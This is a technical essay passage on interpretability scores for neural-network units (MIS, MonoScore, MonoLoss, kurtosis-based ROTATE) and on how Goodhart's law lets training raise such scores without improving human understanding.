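A researcher who has found a pattern by exploration can write down the hypothesis, the expected direction and the smallest effect that would matter, and then test it on models not used in the exploration. Each family of models should stay entirely on one side of this split. A random split of individual models could put one version of ResNet-50 in the exploratory half and eleven in the other, so the second half would partly repeat the first. To test whether a factor such as width causes the pattern, researchers also need to train networks that differ only in that factor, as Szablewski and colleagues tried to do by matching how often their models showed each behaviour.

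People should then check the result, because a bias in the score would appear in the new models as well. The size of the effect determines how many answers this takes. If people are right with probability $p_1$ for one group of units and $p_2$ for another, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

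answers per group. For 80% against 85%, that is about 900. At the 2023 study's cost of roughly 16 cents per valid answer, both groups together would cost less than $300. For 84% against 85%, it is about 20,500 answers per group, or $6,500 in total. A difference of 0.05 percentage points, which would be highly significant among millions of machine scores, would take about eight million answers per group.

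These are minimum figures, because answers about the same unit are not independent. It is therefore better to test more units with fewer answers each. In a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that 30 of the units gave a more stable estimate of the model's average than all 80 with a single image and three trials per unit. They designed the main study accordingly and tested between 545 and 1,305 different units per model. They paid about 440 participants $2.95 each, roughly $1,300 for all six models.

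## Turning a score into a training objective

In their 2023 human study, Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that a model that could estimate a unit's interpretability could help optimise networks directly for interpretability. The MIS provides such an estimate, but its gradient with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere.

### Why gradient descent cannot use the MIS

The MIS can change only when the ranking of the images changes. Suppose the image in 200th place activates the unit at 3.10 and the next one at 3.09. A change in the weights that moves both activations by 0.001 leaves the ranking as it was, so the score stays exactly the same. A larger change that swaps the two images may make the score jump. Plotted against any one weight, the MIS looks like a staircase, with a slope that is zero on every step and undefined at the edges.

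Classification accuracy has the same problem. A tiny change in a network's weights almost never changes whether it classifies a picture correctly. Programmers therefore train on cross-entropy, which falls smoothly as the probability of the correct category rises, and use accuracy only to judge the result. Zimmermann and colleagues hoped for a differentiable approximation of the MIS, which would serve the same purpose as cross-entropy.

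Scores based on written explanations are even harder to differentiate, because the explainer turns a ranking of texts into a sentence, which can only change by whole words. Researchers have dealt with these abrupt changes by holding part of the score fixed, replacing the selection of inputs with smooth weights, or searching without gradients.

### Directions fitted to their explanations

OpenAI held part of the score fixed in its 2023 work on GPT-2 XL, when it looked for directions in activation space that are easier to explain than single neurons. A direction $v$ gives a weight to each of the 6,400 neurons in a layer. The direction's activation at token $t$ is $a_t = v \cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ lists the neurons' activations at that token.

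As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the procedure starts from a random direction and alternates between two steps. First the explainer describes the direction and the simulator predicts its activations, as for a neuron. Then the computer treats the predictions $\hat a_t$ as constants and adjusts $v$ to raise the correlation between $a_t$ and $\hat a_t$. With the predictions fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of the direction,

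$$r(v) = \frac{v^\top c}{\sigma_{\hat a} \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}},$$

where $c$ contains the covariance of each neuron with the predictions, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons, and $\sigma_{\hat a}$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. The best direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1} c$, which is the formula for a linear regression of the predictions on the neurons. The second step therefore moves the direction towards the best linear detector of whatever the current explanation describes. The new direction then gets a new explanation, which may fit it better or worse than the old one did.

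In layer 10, the optimised directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, which is higher than about 98.5% of the layer's neurons, whose average was 0.147. The gap is less surprising given that the procedure can adjust 6,400 numbers to make a direction match its explanation, while a neuron's behaviour is fixed. The procedure can settle on any concept that the explainer can name and the layer represents linearly. This makes it useful for finding readable directions, but the scores don't measure how much of the layer's computation those directions account for.

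OpenAI had also considered whether an explanation might pass information to the simulator in a form that people can't read, and checked that people prefer explanations with higher scores. Optimising a direction adds a risk that this check didn't cover. The simulator supplies the target, so the direction can fit the simulator's mistakes as well as the concept. The optimisation also left GPT-2 XL's weights unchanged, so the result shows that a score can guide gradient descent, but not that a network can learn to have more understandable units.

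### MonoScore

A smooth score can avoid selecting images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) points out that no fixed number of top images suits every unit, because some units are much more specialised than others. Its MonoScore uses every image in a collection and weights each one by how strongly it activates the unit.

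A separate, frozen image encoder turns each image $n$ into a list of numbers $h_n$, scaled to length 1, so that the similarity of two images is $s_{nm} = h_n \cdot h_m$. The unit's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}.$$

The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

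$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

*MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which turned the score into a training objective, uses this weighted average. The formula printed in Pach and colleagues' 2025 paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. By that formula, a unit that activates on 1% of the images could not score above about 0.0001, yet the paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for very sparse units. Pach and colleagues must therefore have computed the weighted average.

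Take three images with embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a fourth on which the unit is silent. The similarities among the first three are 0.8 for images 1 and 2, 0 for images 1 and 3, and 0.6 for images 2 and 3. If the unit's activations on them are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then

$$\text{MS} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{0.55}{1.25} = 0.44.$$

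The fourth image adds nothing to either sum, but it sets the minimum at zero, so the rescaling leaves the other activations unchanged. If training reduces the unit's activation on the third image to zero, only the pair of images 1 and 2 still contributes to the sums, and the score rises to 0.80.

Gradient descent can find this change because the score has a slope for each activation. Ignoring the effect of the rescaling, the slope for image $i$ is

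$$\frac{\partial\, \text{MS}}{\partial \tilde a_i} = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde a_j (s_{ij} - \text{MS})}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Raising the unit's activation on an image increases the score if the image's similarity to the unit's other images is higher than the current score, and decreases it if the similarity is lower. In the example, the slopes for the three images are −0.03, 0.35 and −0.29, so training would strengthen the response to the second image and weaken the response to the third.

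These slopes, each multiplied by the corresponding activation, add up to zero because scaling all the activations by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. So unless every active image resembles the others equally well, weakening the response to some of them can always raise the score. As the score rises, an image also needs a higher average similarity to the others to avoid lowering it. Once a dog detector has reached 0.80, a photograph of a dog with an average similarity of 0.70 to the others lowers the score, even though it belongs to the concept. Responding to more images doesn't in itself raise the score either. With only two active images, the weights cancel and the score is their similarity, whatever the activations are.

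#### What people confirmed

Pach and colleagues checked MonoScore against human judgements of 1,000 pairs of units on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the 16 images that most activated each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each pair, and the majority agreed with MonoScore about 80% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. The study paid its 71 participants two cents per answer, about $60 in total.

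The study supports a narrower claim about MonoScore than the matching task supports about the MIS. People compared how alike two sets of pictures looked and did not have to predict a unit's response to a new picture. They also saw only the top 16 images, while MonoScore covers the full range of activations.

MonoScore also barely distinguishes between units that are always somewhat active. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the original units of CLIP all scored about 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. This is probably because of the rescaling. If a unit's activations spread evenly around a middle value, the typical image gets a weight of about 0.5, so almost every pair of images counts and the score is close to the average similarity of random images. The top 16 images form only 120 of the 1.25 billion pairs in a collection of 50,000, so their coherence has almost no effect on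 the score. To raise such a unit's score, training first has to make it inactive on most images.

The scale also depends on the encoder. The same original units averaged 0.48 when the similarities came from CLIP instead of DINOv2, presumably because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs similar embeddings.

#### From pairs to a single pass

Computing MonoScore pair by pair is too slow for training. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, and 50,000 images form more than a billion. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found an exact shortcut. For each unit, they keep three running totals,

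$$u = \sum_n \tilde a_n, \qquad v = \sum_n \tilde a_n^2, \qquad w = \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n.$$

Squaring the length of $w$ multiplies every weighted embedding by every other one. Each pair of different images then appears twice, and each image also meets itself once. Since $h_n \cdot h_n = 1$, these self-pairs add up to $v$, so

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = v + 2 \sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}.$$

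In the same way, $u^2 = v + 2 \sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m$. Solving both for the sums over pairs gives

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - v}{u^2 - v}.$$

In the example, $u = 2$, $v = 1.5$ and $w = (1.4, 0.8)$, so the score is $(2.6 - 1.5)/(4 - 1.5) = 0.44$, as before. The computer has to go through the images only once.

On 65,536 images, the time fell from 1,516 seconds to 1.2. An epoch of SAE training took 6.81 seconds without the score, 7.08 seconds with the fast version (4% longer) and 1,127 seconds with the pairwise one. For the batches of 2,048 images used in training, the two versions need broadly similar amounts of arithmetic, so much of the speedup in training probably comes from replacing a loop with one large matrix multiplication.

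### Training with MonoLoss

The MonoLoss objective is one minus the average MonoScore of the active units in a batch, and it joins the ordinary loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda \left( 1 - \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \text{MS}_k \right).$$

The set $K$ contains the units with at least two active images in the batch. If an SAE has 8,192 units and 64 are active per image, a unit is active on an average of 16 images in a batch of 2,048. Rarer units often drop out of the sum, and the scores of the remaining units are noisy.

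Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SAEs of four designs on features from three image models, using two image datasets. MonoScore rose in 23 of the 24 combinations and fell slightly, from 0.410 to 0.406, for a basic SAE on SigLIP2 features. The table gives the ImageNet results for BatchTopK, the design with the best trade-off. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the original features that the SAE reproduces. Class purity is the share of a unit's activating images that come from its most common ImageNet category.

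| Source of the features | MonoScore | $R^2$ | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.437 → 0.602 | 0.846 → 0.840 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.466 → 0.583 | 0.846 → 0.848 | 0.233 → 0.326 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.245 → 0.646 | 0.787 → 0.763 | 0.152 → 0.723 |

Reconstruction got only slightly worse, with $R^2$ never falling by more than 0.05 in any combination. Making an SAE sparser also raises MonoScore but can reduce $R^2$ far more. When Pach and colleagues cut the number of active units per image from 20 to one, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.37, but $R^2$ fell from 66.8% to 31.3%. Their setup differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used a separate $\lambda$ for nearly every combination, ranging from 0.00003 to 0.9, so someone applying the loss to a new model would have to find a good value first. They trained with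 a single random seed.

Class purity improved in all 12 pairings of SAE design and image model. This is better evidence than the rise in MonoScore, because purity is measured against human labels that the loss did not use. But purity also favours narrow units. A unit that activates on a single photograph has a purity of 1, while a perfect dog detector would score below 0.01, because ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds. The largest gains came from the supervised transformer, perhaps because features trained to separate labelled categories are easier to sort by category.

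The sample images suggest a benefit in the middle of the activation range. Without MonoLoss, one unit's strongest images show polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones include sports and food. With MonoLoss, the same unit responds mostly to bears at every strength. People in the 2023 study did much worse once the queries were less extreme, so units that stay coherent further down the ranking would address a known weakness. But not every unit stays coherent, and one that responds most strongly to goats also responds weakly to trucks, monkeys and insects.

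#### Silent units and narrow units

Raising $\lambda$ silenced some units, and at the largest value tried on SigLIP2 features, nearly 40% of the units dropped to a score of zero. This can happen because the loss averages scores over active units only. If 60 units score 0.7 and 40 score 0.3, the average is 0.54, and silencing the weaker 40 raises it to 0.70. The published averages count silent units as zero, so silencing a unit doesn't inflate them. On features from the supervised transformer, few units fell silent at any setting.

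Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used the loss while fine-tuning two image models, ResNet-50 and CLIP. Applying it directly made the model overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept MonoScore high. They suggest this happened because the last layer had not originally been trained to produce monosemantic responses. They then inserted an extra linear layer before the classifier and applied the loss to its outputs. This avoided the overfitting, but the units with improved scores are new ones, so the experiments do not establish whether the thousands of units inside the original network became easier to understand.

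Training with the loss can produce very narrow units. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared two units from ResNet-50s fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Both units held the same position near the top of the MonoScore ranking, but one came from a network trained without the loss and the other from a network trained with it. The first activated on 2,837 images, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. The second activated on only 73, and the samples shown were all horses. They present this as evidence of selectivity, and the second unit is easier to name. But CIFAR-10 has 1,000 horses in its test set and 5,000 in its training set, so the unit does not activate on more than 92% of them. Someone who labelled it "horse" and expected it to activate on a new picture of a horse would usually be wrong. Other units may cover the remaining horses, but then the concept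 is spread over many units and a person would need to know what distinguishes them.

Another pair of units comes from a fine-tuned CLIP model. Without the loss, a unit that activated on 6,181 images, including frogs, dogs, deer and cars, had a MonoScore of 0.795. Its counterpart with the loss activated on 51 images, mostly of brown animals, and scored 0.848. The mixed unit therefore scored only about 0.05 lower than the fairly coherent one. The gap may be small because CLIP, which supplied the similarities during fine-tuning, gives unrelated pictures high similarities.

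#### Accuracy and the missing human test

The results suggest that adding MonoLoss lowers accuracy little, if at all. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the strongest of the four settings but was slightly below 80.34% at the other three. On the CIFAR datasets, the best settings gained between 0.11 and 0.43 percentage points. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe these as consistent gains, but they report one figure per setting and highlight the best. With 50,000 test images, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 0.18 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the ImageNet gain needs repeating.

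Neither the main text nor the appendices report a test with people. The evidence that MonoLoss makes units more understandable consists of MonoScore, class purity and sample images that the researchers themselves describe. Pach and colleagues' human study doesn't test this, because its units came from networks and SAEs trained without MonoScore. Repeating that study with MonoLoss units would cost about $60 at the same rates, but a matching task that includes ordinary pictures of the concept would better test units as narrow as the horse unit.

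### A statistic of the weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) computes a smooth score from a language model's weights alone, without using activations or similarities. Multiplying a neuron's output weights $w$ by the model's output matrix $U$ gives $z = wU$, which has one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each number measures how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. Avrahamy and colleagues hypothesize that a neuron with one clear meaning has a large effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest.

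Kurtosis measures this. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of $z$, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{i=1}^{V} \left( \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma} \right)^4.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron promotes $k$ tokens equally and doesn't affect the others, the kurtosis is about $V/k$, or 10,000 for ten tokens out of 100,000. Earlier researchers had identified neurons that promote a single concept in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Their median kurtosis was at the 90th and 95th percentiles, respectively, of random neurons from the same layers. So neurons with a single meaning often have high kurtosis, at least among those that other methods had already picked out.

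Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, rotates the weight vector $w$ into a new vector $v$ by minimising

$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The last part keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. Without it, the search could drift to any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. Repeating the search unchanged would find the same direction, so the method masks the tokens that contributed most to each result and starts over, 50 times per weight vector. Each resulting direction, called a channel, is meant to capture one of the neuron's meanings.

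Kurtosis also has a loophole. By the formula above, a direction that promotes one token scores ten times as high as one that promotes ten related tokens. The search is especially likely to end up at glitch tokens, which were rare in the training data and can have embeddings of extreme length. Avrahamy and colleagues call these tokens "degenerate attractors" and mask them from the start, which worked because earlier researchers had already identified them.

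To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and then write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Across four layers of two models, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, compared with 34% to 49% for the better of two SAE-based methods. Random baselines passed 17% to 25% of the time, well above the 5% expected from the significance threshold, so the advantage over these baselines is more informative than the raw pass rates.

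This test uses the neuron's actual behaviour, which kurtosis ignores, so it guards against directions that merely have striking vocabulary lists. But ROTATE, like OpenAI's search for directions, leaves the model unchanged, so the network can't learn to evade the score. Adding kurtosis to a model's training loss would be a different experiment, because the network could then learn to do so. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis in OLMo-2 rises sharply early in training even without such a term, mainly in the middle and final layers.

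### Earlier penalties on explanations

Researchers had trained networks for better explanations well before there were scores for single units. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez let a person mark parts of the input that should not influence the answer. They then penalised the network's sensitivity to those parts by adding

$$\lambda \sum_{n, d} \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_k(x_n) \right)^2$$

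to the loss, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked feature $d$ of input $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the probability of category $k$. This can stop a classifier from relying on, say, a watermark. It makes the network's reasons agree with a person's view of the task, but the network's internal units may remain as hard to interpret as before.

ExpO, proposed by Gregory Plumb and colleagues in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020), needs no markings. It is designed for explanations that approximate a network near one input with a simple linear formula. One version of the penalty measures how badly the formula fits the network on nearby inputs, and the other measures how much the explanation changes between neighbouring inputs. Both are smooth, so gradient descent can reduce them. In a user study by Plumb and colleagues, people found the regularised model's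 explanations more useful for a task. This is a precedent for training on a proxy and then confirming the benefit with people, though for explanations of single predictions rather than of units.

### Searching without gradients

A search only has to compare scores, so the staircase shape of the MIS is no obstacle to it. The simplest version tries many network designs and keeps the good ones. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, did this with a score they call introspectability. They average a network's activations over all the validation images in a class, across all layers, and measure how far apart the results lie for different classes:

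$$\frac{2}{C(C-1)} \sum_{c<k} D\big(\bar\Phi^{(c)}, \bar\Phi^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\bar\Phi^{(c)}$ is the average activation for class $c$, and $D$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The networks share a building block with six connections, each using one of five operations, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible designs. The search starts with a random population and trains each network in the ordinary way. It then creates new designs by combining and altering the encodings of successful ones. Carmichael and colleagues favour networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and introspectability. This leaves a range of compromises to choose from, whereas a weighted sum of the two measures would require choosing the weights in advance.

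On CIFAR-10, adding introspectability as a second goal raised the highest introspectability score in the population from 0.328 to 0.552. The best accuracy was about the same (87.9%, compared with 87.7%), but the most accurate network may not be the most introspectable one. Median accuracy fell from 84.3% to 74.6%, as one would expect when the search keeps less accurate networks for their introspectability. Adding a regularisation term raised the top score further, to 0.654. On a harder dataset of tiny ImageNet images, the second goal by itself raised the top score only slightly, from 0.301 to 0.317.

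A network could also score well on introspectability even if nobody could make sense of its units, because introspectability measures how differently the network represents classes such as cats and lorries. The same search could use the MIS instead. Scoring 1,000 candidates would take about as much computing as the survey of 835 models, and training the candidates would take far more.

It is also possible to search over the weights themselves. Averaging a staircase over small random nudges turns it into a ramp, and the slope of the ramp can be estimated from scores alone:

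$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(w + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, S(w + \sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the nudges. With 100 nudges per step and up to an hour for each score, one step could take up to 100 GPU hours. The estimate would still be very noisy for a network like ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. A smooth score such as MonoScore yields the slope for every weight at once, at a few per cent of the cost of training.

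Since a search needs only a few hundred scores, or even fewer, people can supply them. Isaac Lage, Andrew Ross and colleagues tried this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). They treated interpretability as a prior, a preference among models that exists before anyone looks at the data $X$, so that the best model $M$ maximises

$$p(M \mid X) \propto p(X \mid M)\, p(M).$$

The computer first finds models that fit the data well, meaning those with a high $p(X \mid M)$. User studies then estimate $p(M)$ from how quickly people can work out what a model will predict. An algorithm keeps the number of studies small by choosing the next model to test based on the results for similar ones. The models were small and simple compared with modern image networks. Even so, the participants' results favoured different proxies on different datasets, so no single machine score could have replaced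 the user studies on every dataset.

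## How an optimised score stops tracking understanding

Training a network on an interpretability score helps only if the score still tracks human understanding while gradient descent raises the score. Goodhart's law is the usual reason to doubt that it will. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, some much more serious for interpretability than others.

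### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant write $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the measure used as a proxy for it. Here $G$ is how well people understand a unit and $M$ is the unit's interpretability score.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error. Picking the units with the highest scores therefore also favours units with large positive errors. If a researcher keeps the 42 highest-scoring units of GoogLeNet, a few may be there because their 20 tasks happened to be easy for DreamSim.

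In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks its goal over the range where the relationship was observed but stops tracking it at extreme values. The measure may have been a simplification whose error was too small to notice in the ordinary range, or it may behave differently outside that range, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. For example, if a unit responds to hundreds of similar photographs, they probably share a concept. Two photographs taken a second apart are even more similar, but if the unit responds only to those, nobody can tell which of their many common details matters.

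In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the measure in a way that bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes pupils' grades, which adds nothing to what they have learned. Locality could fail in this way. It was associated with better human predictions in Colin and colleagues' study, perhaps because local responses pick out distinct parts of objects. A training penalty that confines every response to a small patch would raise locality without giving the patch any recognisable content.

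In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. Suppose a regulator requires an average MIS of 0.88, and a developer's model has 100,000 units that average 0.85. Adding 50,000 trivial colour detectors that score 0.97 raises the average to 0.89 without changing the original units. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

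Ordinary training mostly runs into the extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law rather than the adversarial one, because gradient descent has no goals of its own. The regressional variant, which is much milder, is the main problem when the score is only used to choose among units that have already been trained.

### What selection costs

Suppose that score and understanding are normally distributed across a network's units with a correlation of $r = 0.8$, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Units with a score of $m$ then have an average understanding of

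$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = r\,m = 0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$$

when $m = 3$. Single units vary around 2.4 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, so about five in six lie above 1.8 and almost none falls below the network's average. A researcher who selects by score gets somewhat less than the score promises, but still gets very understandable units.

For the MIS, the loss may be smaller still. Its correlation with human answers on single units was 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.82 set by noise in those answers. Its correlation with noise-free answers would then be about $0.80/0.82 \approx 0.98$, and the expected value would be 2.9 standard deviations above average instead of 2.4. This applies only to performance on the matching task. If the score's correlation with some broader kind of understanding were 0.3, the same units would be expected to be only 0.9 standard deviations above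 average in that kind of understanding.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' theorem predicts the shortfall. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no choice of an inexact measure avoids it. Both are right, because multiplying every score by 0.8 corrects the estimates of understanding but keeps the same ranking, and so selects the same units. The correction changes the selection only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3.0 that keeps 60% of its value after correction (1.8) ranks below a score of 2.5 that keeps 90% (2.25).

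The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart was describing. The arithmetic supports this, because a higher score goes with better understanding at the same rate throughout, so the relationship between them doesn't collapse.

This depends on the errors being normally distributed, though. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount (the tail of the discrepancy). They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

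Rare faults can dominate the highest scores. Suppose one unit in 10,000 has a fault that gives it a score of 6, although it is only as understandable as the average unit. Among units scoring above 3, about 7% have the fault, and the group's average understanding is 2.4. Raising the cutoff to 4 increases the faulty share to about 76% and lowers average understanding to 0.8. In this example the problem is easy to fix, because a person who looks at a few of the top units will soon notice the faulty ones.

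### Why training is different

Selection can only pick from units that already exist. The 835 image models in the survey had about 84,000 units each, so if scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring unit in a model is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from both extremes of the MIS on people, so selecting units from ordinary networks stays roughly within the range they validated.

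To see how training can leave that range, suppose the score is made up of understanding and an unrelated artefact $X$, such as how often a unit's images share a background:

$$M = 0.8\,G + 0.6\,X.$$

If $G$ and $X$ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and understanding is again 0.8. Units that reach $M = 3$ by selection have on average $G = 2.4$ and $X = 1.8$. Large values of either are rare, and this is the most likely combination that gives $M = 3$.

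Gradient descent responds to how much each change harms the network's task performance, not to how rare a combination is among natural units. Suppose this harm grows with the square of the change, and shifting the artefact does a tenth as much harm as the same shift in understanding. The least harmful way to reach a score of 3 then minimises $G^2 + X^2/10$, which gives $G = 0.57$ and $X = 4.2$. The score is the same as before, but understanding has risen by less than a quarter as much.

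Only about one natural unit in 90,000 would have an artefact that large, so a human study of a few hundred units would almost certainly include none. The formula may not hold at such values, for instance if an extreme artefact makes a unit harder to understand. If both changes were equally easy for the network to make, training would produce the same combination as selection. The danger therefore depends on which change is easier and by how much, which a correlation across natural units doesn't measure.

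### Cheap ways to raise a score

#### Activating on near-duplicates

In the earlier example with four images, dropping one image raised a unit's MonoScore from 0.44 to 0.80. A unit that keeps dropping images may end up with two nearly identical photographs and a score close to 1.

The usual remedy is to keep the original loss, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do, so that the SAE must still reproduce the network's activations on every image that a unit has dropped. But other narrow units can do that. The narrow horse unit in their study activated on 73 images, so 14 units of that size could cover the 1,000 horses in CIFAR-10's test set, and all 14 could score well. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an SAE with unlimited units and one active unit per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight into the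 network.

Language models have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. An SAE that has a unit for "pig" can use one fewer active unit by keeping its "mammal" unit off for pigs. This improves sparsity without making reconstruction worse, because the "pig" unit supplies the missing information, so a task or reconstruction term can't prevent absorption. Absorption may leave a unit that activates on 95% of the words starting with S and misses the rest for no apparent reason. Testing a unit on ordinary examples of its concept, including ones that barely activate it, would reveal the gaps, but this requires knowing the concept and having labelled examples.

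#### Silencing units

MonoLoss averages scores over active units only. Its only safeguard against silencing units applies when none are active, in which case the loss is 1, as if every score were zero. Scoring silent units as zero and averaging over all units would remove the incentive to silence weak ones. In the earlier example of 100 units, silencing the weaker 40 would then lower the average from 0.54 to 0.42 instead of raising it to 0.70.

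That change would also penalise good detectors of rare concepts, because a batch of 2,048 images often contains fewer than two examples of such a concept. And it could fill the spare units with duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes feature sharding, in which several units add nearly the same direction to the network's activations but activate in different contexts. A "colour" unit might split into one for colour near gendered words and another for colour elsewhere. Each shard can look coherent, and none is silent, so a penalty on silent units may encourage sharding.

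Sharding seems to be fairly common even without such a penalty on interpretability. Among pairs of SAE units with similar output directions, 21.5% activated at largely separate positions in the text. Such pairs are also more common among the units that contribute most activation. In the median SAE, the top quarter of units by this measure had 1.64 times as many near-identical partners per unit as the average. Comparing output directions finds candidate shards with little compute, but deciding whether two of them represent one concept requires examining what each does in the network.

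#### Moving computation out of sight

A score covers only the parts of a network chosen for scoring. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, for example, added an extra layer to their image models, but the units below it could stay as entangled as before. An SAE's units also omit whatever it fails to reconstruct, and a specially designed activation function can make some features readable while hiding others in small activations.

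Causal tests measure how much of the computation passes through the scored units. A common one for SAEs replaces a language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. With losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

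An average like this can hide rare failures. Suppose a behaviour occurs at one token in 100,000 and the SAE misses it completely, which adds 5 to the loss at that token. The average loss rises by only 0.00005, so a developer worried about rare misbehaviour would learn nothing from the 98%.

RAVEL, a more specific test in *SAEBench*, transfers the values of selected SAE units from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that its people speak French. This shows whether the chosen units carry one fact without affecting others. But it works only for facts the experimenters thought to test, and computation that has moved out of the scored units could involve anything.

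#### Exploiting the similarity model

Training can find groups of images that MonoScore's frozen image encoder wrongly places together. It can't create new errors, because the photographs and the encoder don't change, but there may already be many. If the encoder misjudges only one in a million of the pairs in a collection of 50,000 images, 1,250 pairs are misleading.

Computing a held-out score with a different encoder is the natural check. In the example above, the trained unit had $G = 0.57$ and $X = 4.2$. A second score with the same formula but its own artefact $X'$, correlated with $X$ at $\rho$, would have an expected value of about

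$$0.8 \times 0.57 + 0.6 \times 4.2\,\rho \approx 0.45 + 2.5\,\rho.$$

Suppose the trained score is 3. If the two encoders make unrelated errors, the held-out score is 0.45 and the exploit is obvious. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the held-out score is 2.7, which is close enough to the trained score to hide the exploit. Encoders trained on similar photographs could easily share many errors. A researcher who tries 50 versions of the loss and keeps the one with the best held-out score has also begun to optimise that score, and people disagree about how long a check stays independent once it guides decisions.

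A random baseline reveals a related problem, in which a new method inflates all scores. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a better way of translating a language model's internal directions into words. Automated interpretability scores rose for those directions, but also for randomly generated matrices. Without that baseline, the improvement would have looked far larger than it was. A high SAE score can mislead in the same way if it isn't compared with the score for an SAE of a random network. The baseline doesn't detect exploits learned in training, because random matrices aren't trained.

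#### What human checks can catch

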